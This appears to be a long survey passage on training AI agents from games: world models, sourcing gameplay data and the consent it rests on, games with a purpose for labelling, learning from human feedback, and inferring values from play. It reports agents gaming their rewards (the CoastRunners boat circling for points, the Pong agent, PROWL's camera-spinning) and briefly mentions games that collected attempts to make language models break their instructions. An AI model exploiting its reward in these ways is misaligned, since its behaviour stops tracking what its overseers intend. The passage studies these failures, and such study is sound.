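The paper proves that if a policy can vary freely in how likely it is to take each action, there are almost always two policies that the model ranks in the wrong order, unless it ranks all policies correctly or gives them all the same value. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a pair, or that the loss will be large. The paper also derives a planning length within which the model cannot reverse the order of two policies whose real values differ by more than a chosen limit.

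To limit the effect of world-model errors, Dreamer 4 penalizes the policy for straying from the clone, which keeps it close to recorded situations, where the world model is more accurate. The researchers also trained the world model's predictions on ordinary play instead of selected successes, since a model trained mainly on successes would predict too many of them.

In work from 2026, researchers try to correct the world model as the policy changes. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes World-VLA-Loop, which collects new experience with each updated policy and uses it to retrain the world model. It also describes Horizon Imagination, which generates several future frames at once to make longer practice feasible. In *On Training in Imagination* (2026), Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues study how to divide a limited budget between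 data for predicting the world and data for predicting rewards.

*PROWL* (2026) instead trains a second policy to find the world model's errors in Minecraft, so that the model can learn from them. This policy can also exploit its reward. When the researchers only weakly limited how far it could drift from normal play, it learned to turn the camera about twice as fast as more tightly limited versions did. This produced large errors that were of little use for training the world model.

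### Who supplies the play, and on what terms

All these methods depend on human players, who have agreed to very different things. The people who played for SIMA 2 gave informed consent and were paid, and Google DeepMind licensed the commercial games. At the VPT project's rate of about $20 an hour, paying people to play for 70,000 hours would have cost $1.4 million, which helps explain why researchers use public videos.

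NitroGen's videos came from 818 creators. Magne and colleagues describe the videos as publicly available and don't mention asking for permission. Creators who show their controller on screen have chosen to let viewers see how they play, but that doesn't mean they agreed to have their videos used to train a model. Some videos also show chat messages from livestream viewers, who had even less reason to expect this use.

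A third source is game companies' records of play on their own services. In June 2026 Arkadium (2026), which makes browser games, launched GameLab to sell AI developers human play data, game environments and tests. Arkadium claims 22 million monthly players, 1.7 billion plays a year, 150 billion human decisions and 200 billion gameplay images. It also claims agreements with "the leading Frontier Labs", but doesn't name the labs.

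These figures come from the seller and measure only quantity. A "decision" could be a difficult choice in gin rummy or one letter in a crossword. Company records have an advantage over video because the software can store the exact game state and move. But Arkadium's announcement includes no experiment in which a model improved after training on the data.

Arkadium also did not explain in the announcement what players had agreed to, whether it removes identifying details, or whether players can refuse. Many players may not know the company, because it also supplies games to other organisations' websites, including those of The Washington Post and AARP, the American association for older people.

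A player's move times and mistakes may give clues to their memory, reaction speed and willingness to take risks, and years of puzzle results might show a decline in health. Arkadium advertises more than 50 "player archetypes", so it already sorts players by how they play.

In the European Union, data protection law covers play records that a company can link to a particular person, even if the company has replaced the person's name with a code. The company needs a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the player's, and must tell players what it uses the data for. A vague clause in the terms of service about improving the company's games would probably be a weak basis for selling records to an AI developer. California lets residents tell companies above a certain size not to sell their personal information. Neither law restricts truly anonymous data, but a long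 record of one person's play may be distinctive enough to identify them.

It is hard to say who owns recorded play. A game's publisher usually holds the copyright in its artwork and code, and the creator of a gameplay video may have rights in the commentary and editing. A list of key presses is closer to a fact than to a creative work, so copyright may not protect it. In practice, whoever stores the records controls them, subject to privacy law and the contract with the player. Courts in several countries are still deciding when AI developers may train on copyrighted work without permission.

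### What carries over to robots and computers

Training methods carry over fairly easily from one domain to another, as AlphaZero's did between board games. NitroGen adapts the design of a robot model, and World-VLA-Loop trains the kind of policy that many robots use, which turns images and instructions into actions. Baker and colleagues suggested applying inverse dynamics to recordings of people using computers, although they tested it only in Minecraft.

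A trained policy is more closely tied to its games. The same button may make a character jump in one game and open a door in another, and NitroGen's small gain on tasks specific to one game shows that a model still has much to learn about each new game. NitroGen also reacts to a single frame and can't follow instructions or plan far ahead, so it is of little use for office work.

SIMA 2 is a better candidate for computer use. It works with an ordinary keyboard and mouse, follows instructions and can find the right button in a menu it has never seen. However, its memory is short, and it struggles with long tasks that require it to check whether it has met a goal. It also learned in games, where a wrong click rarely does much harm. An agent that handles someone's email needs to be much more careful.

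Using these agents to control robots is further off. A policy doesn't learn how hard to grip a cup from game controls. NitroGen's test software also pauses the game while the model chooses its next action, which is impossible in the physical world. SIMA 2 did navigate realistic scenes from Genie 3, a world model that generates places from a description. Practice in city scenes also improved its results in most of the natural scenes, as scored by Gemini. This suggests that navigation could transfer to robots sooner than object handling, which Hafner and colleagues describe as a weakness of models like Genie 3.

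Hafner and colleagues also trained Dreamer 4's world model on robot videos. People could steer the imagined robot to pick up objects and turn over a bowl, but the researchers did not train a policy to control a real robot. Researchers could directly test whether training on games helps robots by repeating NitroGen's comparison with a robot. They would train two copies of a model on the same robot data, one of them after training on games, and measure which completes more tasks.

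## Games that produce labels as people play

In a game with a purpose, the designer writes the rules so that ordinary play produces the data a researcher wants, such as a word for what a picture shows, whereas recordings of commercial games contain whatever the players happened to do. Players of a game with a purpose want points rather than accurate labels, so the rules have to make a truthful answer the best way to score.

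### One round of the ESP Game

The best-known example is the ESP Game, which von Ahn and Dabbish described in *Labeling Images with a Computer Game*. In 2003, computer vision couldn't reliably identify what was in a photograph, and paying people to label every image on the web would have been extremely expensive.

The software pairs two strangers at random and shows them the same picture. They can't communicate, and their only instruction is to type the same word as their partner. Suppose the picture shows a handbag. One player types "purse", "bag" and "brown", and the other types "handbag" and then "purse". They have matched on "purse", so both get points, the word becomes a label, and the next picture appears. Each pair has two and a half minutes and gets a large bonus for matching on 15 pictures.

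The picture is the only thing the two players know they have in common, so each player's best guess at what the other will type is a word for something in it, even though neither has to describe it.

The next pair to see the picture of the handbag finds "purse" on a list of taboo words. They can't type it, its plural or any phrase that contains it, so they might agree on "leather", which then joins the list. The list can grow to six words, and it pushes players from general words to more specific ones. When pairs keep passing on a picture, the software stops showing it for several months.

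The rules still favour obvious words. A player who recognises a rare breed of dog does better to type "dog", because the partner may not know the breed. Taboo words reduce this problem only after earlier pairs have used up the obvious choices.

To check the labels, von Ahn and Dabbish showed 15 people the first six labels for each of 20 pictures. On average, they said they would use 5.1 of the six to describe the picture to someone who couldn't see it, and that 0.1 had nothing to do with it. The sample came from pictures with more than five labels, so it left out those that players had found hard to agree on.

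### Guessing games and comparing games

Verbosity, a later game from the same research group, collects commonsense facts. One player sees a secret word, such as "milk", and sends hints, such as "it is white". The other player sees only the hints, and both win if that player guesses the word. A false hint makes a correct guess less likely, so the first player has a reason to be accurate. However, a hint such as "it rhymes with silk" would help the guesser but teach a program nothing about milk.

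TagATune collects descriptions of music and other sounds. Two players each hear a clip and type descriptions that the other can read. They then decide whether they heard the same clip, and they score only if both are right. Someone who describes a violin solo as loud drumming will probably mislead their partner, and then neither will score. This design suits music because two people can describe a piece accurately without typing the same word, which the ESP Game requires them to do. To discourage guessing, TagATune gives more points for longer runs of correct answers.

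### How much each player contributes

A game that produces labels quickly is of little use if people give up after five minutes. Von Ahn and Dabbish later proposed a measure that takes account of both speed and appeal:

expected contribution = labels per hour × average lifetime play

Lifetime play is the total time a person spends on a game before quitting for good. A game that yields 200 labels an hour and that people play for 30 minutes in total produces 100 labels per player, the same as a game that yields 50 an hour and that people play for two hours.

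The published figures for the ESP Game are 233 labels per hour of a person's play and an average of 91 minutes of total play per person, which gives 353 labels per player. The hourly rate is probably twice what it should be, because in the original paper a pair of players produced 3.89 labels a minute, or 233 an hour between them. That is about 117 an hour for each player, or 177 over 91 minutes.

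By July 2008, 200,000 players had produced more than 50 million labels, or about 250 each, which is between the two estimates. One possible reason is that the software can pair a person with a recording of an earlier player when nobody else is available. A new label then takes only one person's time.

Von Ahn and Dabbish calculated that 5,000 people playing around the clock could put one label on each of the 425 million images in Google's index in 31 days. If each person played for 91 minutes in total, it would take about 2.5 million people to keep 5,000 playing for the full 31 days.

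### Checking and combining the labels

The simplest check is to mix in items with known answers and discard the work of players who get them wrong. Each test item uses a turn that could have produced a new label.

Another check is to accept a label only after several pairs have agreed on it. How much this helps depends on the kind of label. Two players who type random words will hardly ever match, so even one match is good evidence. On a yes-or-no question, two players who guess at random will agree half the time, so one match is weak evidence. If three players who are each right 80% of the time give the same answer to such a question, it has a 98% chance of being right, assuming that both answers were equally likely beforehand and that players err independently. In practice, a misleading picture can fool everyone, and more votes won't fix that.

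Players can also cheat together. If a large group agreed online to type "a" for every picture, its members would match whenever they were paired. The ESP Game starts new games every 30 seconds and pairs people at random, so friends who log in together are unlikely to play together. It also doesn't pair two players from the same internet address. A sudden fall in the average time pairs take to agree would suggest mass cheating by this method. The operators could then pair people with recordings of honest play, where typing "a" doesn't work.

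Some players are much more reliable than others, so a simple majority vote wastes information. For a yes-or-no question, the best weight for a player's vote is:

w = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

Here p is the probability that the player answers correctly. Suppose five players judge whether a sentence in a news report is biased:

| Players | Accuracy | Answer | Weight of each vote | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
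| Two reliable players | 90% | biased | 2.20 | 4.39 |
| Three weak players | 60% | not biased | 0.41 | 1.22 |

A majority vote would label the sentence "not biased", but the weighted vote labels it "biased". Under the same assumptions as before, the weighted vote's label has a 96% chance of being right.

Each player's accuracy is hard to measure. Someone who gets nine of ten test items right could have a true accuracy as low as 56%. If there are no test items, software can start from the majority's answers, score each player against them, recount the votes with more weight for players who scored higher, and repeat. This works badly when most players share a mistake, because the software then treats the few who are right as unreliable.

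### Writing items that models get wrong

As models became better at labelling ordinary pictures and sentences, researchers began using games to collect harder material. *Fool Me Twice* (Eisenschlos, Dhingra and colleagues, 2021) had Google employees write true and false claims based on Wikipedia pages. Other players then had to pick out the false claim from a pair.

The voter can win up to 120 points but loses some by taking time or asking for evidence. If the voter answers correctly with 70 points left, the voter keeps those and the author gets the other 50. If the voter is wrong, neither scores. Authors are told to write claims that would fool people, but they earn more from claims that voters can settle only after studying a lot of evidence. The scoring therefore discourages claims that are impossible to check.

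The game produced 12,968 claims, and voters were wrong 20.4% of the time. BERT, a small language model from 2018, classified 78.1% of the claims correctly when given the right evidence, compared with 93.3% on FEVER, an earlier dataset written by paid workers. Without evidence, its accuracy was 61.9% on the game's claims and 79.1% on FEVER, so the wording of the game's claims gave fewer clues to the answer. The scores for people and BERT aren't directly comparable, because people chose between two claims under a time limit.

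In Fool Me Twice, the opponents are people. Bitton, Bitton-Guetta and colleagues (2022), in *WinoGAViL*, added a model as a rival. One player sees between five and twelve pictures, types a one-word cue and marks the pictures that go with it. For example, a player might mark a puppy and a full moon for the cue "werewolf". The model and three other people then try to choose the same pictures. Their score is:

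score = 100 × pictures in both selections ÷ pictures in either selection

If the model picks the moon and a tractor, the two selections share one picture out of three, so it scores 33. The player who wrote the cue gets one score for fooling the model, which is 100 minus the model's score, and another that is the average score of the three human solvers. Players earned a cash bonus only if the human average was at least 80, and the bonus grew as the model did worse.

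Bitton and colleagues kept the 3,568 associations that reached this human average. New human solvers then scored 90 to 92, partly because the associations had been selected this way. The best of the seven models tested, ViLT, scored 52 to 55.

Today's models are much larger than BERT and ViLT and would probably score much higher on both tests. But both datasets have been public for years, so part of a high score could be due to test items appearing in the training data.

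Other public games have gathered hundreds of thousands of attempts by players to make a language model break its instructions.

### How the rival model shapes the data

Players learn a model's weaknesses and target them, as one WinoGAViL player described doing. If the rival model can't count, players will write many cues about numbers, and a later model that can count will do well on the test even if it has improved at nothing else. The data may also contain too few ordinary cases, so a model trained only on this data could get worse at everyday tasks.

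Bitton and colleagues tried to limit this problem. Players had only one chance per association to fool the model, and the team did not drop associations just because the model had solved them. Their results still hint at a skew against the rival, a version of CLIP, which is a model that matches pictures with text. On a comparison set that the team built from an existing collection of word associations, four versions of CLIP scored 70 to 74 and ViLT came last with 59, but ViLT came first on the game's data. The two sets also test somewhat different kinds of association, so the rival may not fully explain the difference.

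Fool Me Twice shows a similar pattern. As players wrote claims, they saw which words helped a simple keyword-based search program find the evidence, so that they could avoid those words. On the measure that Eisenschlos and colleagues used, this kind of program scored 25.3 on FEVER but 10.4 on the game's claims. A search program based on a neural network, which players didn't see, fell less, from 32.0 to 25.3.

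### Games compared with paid annotation

The usual alternative to a game is to pay people for each label through an online service. *SentenceRacer*, by Hata, Leung and colleagues (2015), claims that a game can produce better image descriptions than paid workers do, at no cost. One player writes a sentence about a picture, and the others try to guess its words. Checkers approved 87.8% of the sentences that players guessed completely, compared with 85.5% of captions by paid workers. But players completely guessed only 49 of the 89 sentences, and the checkers approved little more than half of the rest. Nobody had filtered the paid captions in this way. The game seems useful for picking out good sentences, but the study doesn't show that players write better ones than paid workers.

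*News Ninja* (Hinterreiter, Spinde and colleagues, 2024) used a game for a harder task, recognising biased wording in the news. A tutorial teaches players what to look for. They then tap the biased words in a sentence and swipe to say whether the whole sentence is biased. The game takes the majority answer once at least five players have judged a sentence.

The team tested the game with 100 people and 520 sentences, of which 370 came from a dataset that experts had already labelled. It measured agreement among the players with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance:

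| Who labelled the sentences | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Paid workers with a written introduction, in an earlier study | 0.21 |
| Experts, in an earlier study | 0.39 |
| News Ninja players, sentences from the expert dataset | 0.44 |
| News Ninja players, new sentences | 0.40 |

The players agreed with one another slightly more than the experts had, but this doesn't mean their labels were better, because they had learned from feedback based on the expert dataset, which would make their answers more alike. On new sentences, where they got no immediate feedback, they did about as well as the experts. They did much better than the earlier paid workers, but the tutorial may explain this just as well as the game does. A fairer test would give paid workers the same tutorial and feedback without the game.

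Three researchers also labelled all 520 sentences, and the players' majority answer matched theirs 79.8% of the time. The players' errors were mostly missed bias. The researchers agreed with 96% of the players' "biased" labels but only 68% of their "unbiased" ones. A developer should therefore trust a "biased" label more than an "unbiased" one, which a single accuracy figure for each player would not allow. Hinterreiter and colleagues propose replacing the majority vote with a statistical model that accounts for players' skill and background.

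At £6 an hour, the players' time cost about £215, or 41p a sentence, not counting fees or the work of designing the game. Because everyone was paid, the study can't show how many people would play for free.

*RoFT*, by Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2020), has the same limitation. Its players read a passage one sentence at a time and try to spot where a machine took over from a human writer. They get five points for the exact sentence, fewer for a later one and none for stopping too early. The team designed it as a game to avoid paying people, yet its pilot study paid 200 workers to judge ten passages each. About a quarter of the workers failed an attention check, and the rest found the exact sentence 15.8% of the time. Dugan and colleagues argue that unpaid players would take more care, because workers paid per passage have a reason to rush. That is plausible, but the pilot had no unpaid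 group for comparison.

### Keeping players

Only 7.9% of the RoFT workers continued after earning their pay. If all the others stopped at ten passages, about 16 people supplied over 40% of the 3,244 judgements.

Most games with a purpose have this problem in some form, because nearly everyone plays only briefly. Hinterreiter and colleagues cite earlier work in which 3% of players produced 80% to 90% of the data. Even the unusually popular ESP Game depended heavily on a few enthusiasts. Over 80% of its first 13,630 players came back on another day, but only 33 played more than 1,000 games each. At the average labelling rate, those 33 accounted for at least an eighth of all play.

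It matters who keeps playing when the labels depend on people's views. A small group can label pictures of dogs well, but it is a poorer source of judgements about biased news because people with different politics may disagree.

Designers use points, ranks and leaderboards to keep people playing. In 2008, 42% of ESP Game players had scores within 5,000 points of a threshold between ranks, although these ranges covered less than 2% of the possible scores. The game's designers inferred that people kept playing to reach the next rank. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because scores probably cluster at the low end and the thresholds may too, which would put many players near a threshold whatever their motive.

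Wanting people to play longer can also lead designers to make a game compulsive. Hinterreiter and colleagues say they avoided manipulative features, even if that meant collecting less data. But they acknowledge that News Ninja still uses daily streaks that players can lose and rewards that arrive at unpredictable times.

### Unpaid work

When Google launched its own version of the ESP Game, Techdirt's *Google Takes On ESP Game, But Needs Some Marketing Help* described such games as a way to get free labour from people who don't realise they are working. Von Ahn and Dabbish had presented this as an advantage, asking what would happen if people labelled images "without realizing they were doing so".

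The main defence of not paying players is that they play because they enjoy it, and many would otherwise have spent the time on a game that produced nothing useful. They can also stop whenever they like. The objection is that someone else keeps the value of what they make. At News Ninja's rate of £6 an hour, paying the average ESP player for 91 minutes would have cost about £9, which few players would miss, but paying all 200,000 would have cost about £1.8 million, a substantial saving for a company.

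Enjoying a game isn't enough if players don't know what they are contributing to. Someone might happily label pictures for a tool that describes images to blind people but object to labeling them for a surveillance company. As with the sale of gameplay records, a company can at least tell players who will use the data and for what. Paying them is harder, because pay can attract people who rush. Eisenschlos and colleagues got informed consent from all their players and paid some of them, but did not tie the pay to speed or accuracy.

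## Learning preferences from play and from judgements of play

Developers also want to teach AI systems things that can't be checked as right or wrong, as the label "purse" on a picture can, such as what makes a waterfall look good or when to stop and help someone. For these, they need to know what people prefer. They can ask people to judge an agent's play or study the choices people make as players. The two methods may give different results, because a judge has nothing at stake in the game, while a player usually wants to win.

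### Choosing between two clips

A programmed score can reward the wrong thing. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, describe an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that learned to circle forever collecting bonus points instead of finishing the race.

Researchers had trained agents on human ratings before 2017, but only in simpler settings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) extended the approach to Atari games and simulated robots. AI companies later used the same basic procedure to train language models to give answers that people prefer.

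The agent never sees the game's score. The software picks two clips of the agent's play, each lasting one to two seconds. A person chooses the better clip, calls the two equal or says they can't be compared. The software discards pairs that can't be compared. A reward model learns to predict the person's choices, and reinforcement learning trains the agent to earn more of the predicted reward. The agent's new play then supplies new clips.

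The reward model follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with clips in place of players and exp(R) in place of a player's strength, where R is a clip's total predicted reward. If the totals for two clips are 2 and 1, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is 73%. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random one time in ten, which lowers this probability to 71% and keeps every prediction below 95%. Training adjusts the predicted rewards to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

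For each of seven Atari games, contractors made 5,500 comparisons. That took about five hours and would have cost around $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing. On most games, the agent learned about as well from these comparisons as from the same number of automatic ones based on the real score, or slightly worse.

In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, it did better than an agent trained with the same kind of algorithm on the real score. An agent that drives at random rarely overtakes another car, so the score gives it little to learn from, but the contractors tended to prefer any clip in which the car made progress towards overtaking. Each result from human feedback comes from a single training run, so some of the differences between games may be luck.

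Human comparisons are most useful for behaviour that the score doesn't reward. An agent playing Enduro learned from about 1,300 comparisons to drive level with other cars instead of passing them.

### An agent that exploited its reward model

In one variant of the experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to very long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. A beginner at Pong rarely wins a point, so the reward model probably learned from the early clips that missing the ball is bad, but very little about winning.

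The comparisons in this variant came from the game's real score, so human error can't explain the result. The reward model was trained only on a beginner's play, and the agent then reached situations that the training data didn't cover. Collecting comparisons throughout training reduces the problem, because people can judge each new behavior as it appears.

### Marking progress in a virtual playroom

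Between 2020 and 2022, DeepMind studied agents that follow spoken-style requests in a three-dimensional house full of toys and furniture. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) explains why the team began with imitation. If an untrained agent succeeds once in 1,000 tries, a human judge has to watch about 1,000 attempts before seeing a success to reward.

The team therefore recorded pairs of people playing 610,608 "language games" of up to two minutes each. One player, the setter, received a prompt such as "ask the other player to lift something" and turned it into a typed instruction. The other player, the solver, carried it out. In one game, the setter asked for the object next to the magenta table, apparently meaning a red aeroplane. The solver found a blue keyboard there and lifted that. The solver had followed the instruction, but a program that checked only for the aeroplane would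 have recorded a failure.

*Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) used 2.94 years of play recorded in a larger virtual house. An agent trained to imitate the solvers succeeded in 75% of its live interactions with people.

*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) then added human judgements. People watched one recording at a time and marked the moments when the solver made progress or a mistake. Picking up the right object earned a positive mark, and entering the wrong room earned a negative one. The researchers did not ask people to choose between whole episodes because that is hard when, for example, one person asked for a tower and another asked a question about a duck. The annotators made 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, or about 14 per episode.

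The reward model assigns a value, U, to each moment. If there is a positive mark between two moments, the model learns to give the later one a higher value, again using the Bradley-Terry formula. If the mark is negative, it learns the reverse. The agent's reward at each step is the change in value:

r = U(next moment) − U(this moment)

If picking up the duck raises U from 0.2 to 0.7, the agent earns 0.5. If dropping it lowers U by the same amount, the agent gains nothing by picking it up and dropping it over and over.

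During training, the software replayed the setters' recorded instructions while the agent acted freely. The agent also continued to imitate human solvers. In live tests, people judged 89% of its interactions successful, about 93% of the human solvers' rate. The agent trained only by imitation did significantly worse. On a task that a program could score, placing one object next to another, the added training roughly doubled the success rate. The 89% and the 75% from 2021 come from separate evaluations, so they aren't directly comparable.

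Abramson and colleagues also trained agents on programmed rewards for six simple tasks. These agents did well on those tasks but poorly on people's own requests, which is good evidence that the human marks contained information the programmed rewards lacked.

An annotator who judges play moment by moment may mark a necessary step as a mistake, such as emptying a box onto the floor to reach the toy at the bottom. Abramson and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trained on such judgements may avoid steps that look bad even when the person's goal requires them.

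### Minecraft tasks without a score

The BASALT competitions of 2021 and 2022 asked teams to build agents for four Minecraft tasks: find a cave, make a scenic waterfall, pen up animals without harming a village, and build a house that suits the village. The organisers supplied recordings of people doing the tasks but no programmed reward, because it is hard to write a program that measures how scenic a waterfall is. Human judges watched videos of two agents attempting the same task and chose the better one. The organisers used TrueSkill to turn thousands of these choices into ratings.

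Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, report these average scores for 2022:

| Player | Score |
|---|---|
| Two human experts | 2.43 and 2.17 |
| GoUp, the winning team | 0.73 |
| Imitation agent supplied by the organisers | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | −0.38 |
| Random actions | −1.35 |

GoUp wrote scripts for the parts of each task that a person could describe, and used trained models for the rest, such as recognising animals. KAIROS and KABasalt came closer to the spirit of the competition by building reward models from preferences, but both finished slightly below the organisers' imitation agent. The competition shows that human comparisons can rank agents on tasks with no score, but it provides little evidence that comparisons helped to train them.

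A 2021 result described by Shah and colleagues suggests one reason. One team's reward model predicted the preferred clip more than 80% of the time, but training an agent on it produced no visible improvement. The team had run out of time to collect human judgements, so it used automatic rules, such as always preferring a clip of a person to a clip of an agent. A model can score well on such pairs by recognising human play without learning what makes a good waterfall.

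In 2021, judges called 80% of comparisons a draw. In 2022, the organisers recruited judges from a different service and asked them to justify each choice, and draws fell to between 27% and 44%. The agents had also improved, so the justifications may not explain the drop, but Milani and colleagues found them very helpful for identifying careless answers.

### Live ratings and changing standards

More recent work tries to use feedback that people give while an agent is still learning. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) reanalysed data from a 2024 study in which 50 people watched agents learn bowling, a treasure hunt and hide-and-seek. They continuously rated what they saw on a scale from −1 to 1, for five or ten minutes per game.

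Ji and Chen argue that people's standards rise as an agent improves. Someone might rate an agent's wandering around 0.5 in the first minute and −0.2 in the ninth. A reward model that treats both ratings as correct is trained on contradictory data. Pref-GUIDE therefore compares only ratings from the same five-second window. The ten ratings in each window make 45 pairs, and a pair counts as a tie if its ratings are less than 0.1 apart. In another version, the reward models of all the viewers vote on which behaviour is better. Ji and Chen report that this version outperformed even a detailed reward designed by experts.

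The evidence offered for changing standards is that the same person often gave very different ratings to similar behaviour, but inattention would have the same effect. Voting helps with inattention, but it treats every disagreement as an error. That is reasonable for bowling, where everyone wants the pins to fall, but not for questions on which people's values differ.

The evidence in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) is similarly ambiguous. Its eight participants often gave different ratings to attempts at a simulated control task that had earned similar programmed scores. They may have noticed something that the score didn't measure, or they may have been inconsistent. Asking them to rate some attempts twice would help to show which.

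Other researchers are trying to learn more from each minute of a person's time. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten people compared simulated robots, either two at a time or in larger groups. After 21 minutes of feedback, the group method had produced the better robot in seven of ten sessions. If the methods were equally good, the group method would still win at least seven sessions about 17% of the time, so a larger test is needed to tell whether it is better.

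In all these experiments, people watched an agent rather than playing themselves. *AssistanceZero* (2025) studies the assistance game, a setting closer to live feedback from a player. A person and an AI assistant act in the same world and share one goal, which the assistant has to infer from what the person does. In a Minecraft-like world, a player who lays a row of stones may be starting a wall, and the assistant can help by adding to it. The player gives feedback just by playing, but the assistant has to work out what each action means.

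### Why a choice in a game does not reveal a value

Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer from people's actions the rewards that would explain them. *Beyond Winning and Losing* (2018), which applies these methods to the motives of game players, states the basic assumption that players act to maximise some reward unknown to the researcher. That reward may include both the game's points and the player's own values, and the points can make those values hard to detect.

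Suppose that stealing from another character earns 10 points, and that a player dislikes stealing as much as losing 6 points. Stealing is then worth 4 points to the player overall. If the player tends to choose the better option but not always, the probability of stealing might be:

P(steal) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−0.5 × 4)) = 88%

The 0.5 sets how consistently the player follows the rewards. An analyst who ignores the points sees the player steal almost nine times out of ten and concludes that the player approves of stealing.

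Taking the points into account isn't enough if they never change. A player who doesn't mind stealing at all, but who chooses less consistently (0.2 instead of 0.5), also steals 88% of the time. The analyst can distinguish these players by varying the payoff:

| Points for stealing | Player who dislikes stealing | Less consistent player who doesn't mind stealing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88% | 88% |
| 6 | 50% | 77% |
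| 2 | 12% | 60% |

The first player steals half the time when stealing earns 6 points, so that is the size of the dislike.

A mistake in the inferred preferences would carry over to any agent trained on them. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives its agent the environment's reward plus a predicted human reward weighted by λ. If stealing earns 10 points and has a predicted human reward of −6, an agent with λ = 1 gains 4 by stealing, and one with λ = 2 loses 2. If the analyst has wrongly concluded that people approve of stealing, raising λ makes the agent steal more.

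There is good evidence that payoffs change how people play. In *Reward Shaping for Human Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), two experts played a web game in which every target was worth one point. The researchers inferred how much each expert valued different targets, then changed the points to match, and other players performed better with the new points.

Economists have also used varied payoffs to measure people's values. In a 2002 experiment, James Andreoni and John Miller varied how much it cost participants to give money to someone else, and nearly everyone's choices fitted a consistent set of preferences. This supports using the method when choices involve real money. Points are harder to interpret, because a player who doesn't care about the score will agree not to steal in exchange for very few points, and so will look highly principled. Paying players according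 to their score would reduce this problem, but their choices would still affect only a fictional victim.

### Generosity in a cooking game

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, tried to infer how much people value helping others from a version of the cooking game Overcooked. Two cooks work in separate halves of a kitchen and earn 10 points for each onion soup they deliver. One cook has onions close to the stove, while the other has to walk much further for them. The first cook can leave onions on a bridge for the other, but doing so uses up part of the 60-second round.

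The researchers recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 of whom identified as White and 110 as Latino. Each played the better-placed cook in the first and third rounds and the other cook in the second. The participants didn't know that their partner was a bot.

In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup and White participants shared 0.14. The variation within each group was much larger than this difference, with standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.21, so a person's group is a weak predictor of how they will play. The difference was statistically significant only in the first round.

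Oliveira and colleagues then used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function from each group's play. They report that agents trained with these functions reproduced each group's average level of sharing and could apply it in new situations.

It is less clear that the agents learned the groups' values. In the second round, the bot helped half of the participants, chosen at random. Those who were helped shared about twice as much in the third round as in the first, while the others hardly changed. In relative terms, one minute with a helpful partner made at least as much difference as group membership. An agent trained on the helped participants' third-round play would therefore have inferred that they were much more generous than one trained on their first-round play would have. The helped participants may have been returning a favour or learning how people usually play this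 game.

Players in the kitchen also faced the same trade-off in the first and third rounds. Someone who shared a lot may have cared about the other cook or just not cared about points, as in the stealing example. Varying the time it takes to share an onion would help separate these motives.

### Asking for reasons and second thoughts

A researcher can also ask players why they made a choice. "I needed the points" and "he stole from me first" suggest different values, even if both players stole. In BASALT, written reasons helped the organisers remove careless judgements, which is some evidence that they improve data, though this is a more modest benefit than revealing what people value.

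*CrowdKing* (Petrov, Lu and Beekman, 2025), a small student project, tested reasons more directly. Eight people divided resources between groups, either in answer to a plain question or in a story where they ruled a kingdom, and with or without a written reason. Petrov and colleagues concluded that combining a story with a reason produced the most balanced decisions. But each condition used different dilemmas, such as sharing grain in one and vaccines in another, which could explain the differences. A balanced decision also isn't necessarily closer to what a person values. The project is a useful illustration of the method but doesn't show that it works.

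Another remedy is to compare play with a judgement the player makes later, when no points are at stake. The researcher could show players a recording of the theft and ask whether they stand by it, and whether they would want an AI assistant to do the same for them. The two answers may differ, because someone can enjoy playing a thief and still want an honest assistant.

Reflective answers also have a weakness, because people can say that stealing is wrong without giving anything up. A researcher could test how useful these answers are by inferring one set of preferences from people's play and another from their later judgements of it, then checking which set better predicts how the same people rate a real assistant's behaviour some weeks afterwards.

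## Asking the public through play how AI should behave

Some decisions about AI, such as whom a self-driving car should protect when it can't avoid a crash, affect people who never use the system. Researchers who want the public's view can run a survey or organise a discussion, but a short online game can reach far more people. The largest game of this kind, the Moral Machine, collected about 40 million decisions.

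### Designing a dilemma that people can play

A dilemma has to be short enough for strangers to finish several, but detailed enough for the choice to matter to them. The analyst must also be able to tell which detail influenced the choice. Suppose a car must hit either a child crossing legally or an old man crossing against the lights. If most players spare the child, their reason could be the child's age or the traffic law. To separate the two, the game also has to show dilemmas in which the child is the one breaking the law.

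Every added detail multiplies the number of possible dilemmas. Nine features with two versions each make 512 combinations. The Moral Machine also varied the number and kind of characters, which made about 26 million dilemmas possible. Each player sees only a few, so the software picks the features at random and the analyst combines the answers of many players.

### The Moral Machine

In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) describe a website they launched in June 2016, which drew 2.3 million people from 233 countries and territories. The player sees two pictures of a driverless car whose brakes have failed. In one, the car stays on course and kills one group. In the other, it swerves and kills another. The player clicks on the outcome they prefer.

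A session has 13 dilemmas. Two dilemmas cover each of six comparisons: people or pets, more lives or fewer, young or old, women or men, fit or overweight, and high or low social status. The thirteenth is completely random. In every dilemma the software also randomises which group dies if the car stays on course, whether one group is inside the car, and what the crossing signals show. At the end, players see how their choices compare with other people's and can share the result.

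To measure the influence of one feature, the researchers estimated its average marginal component effect:

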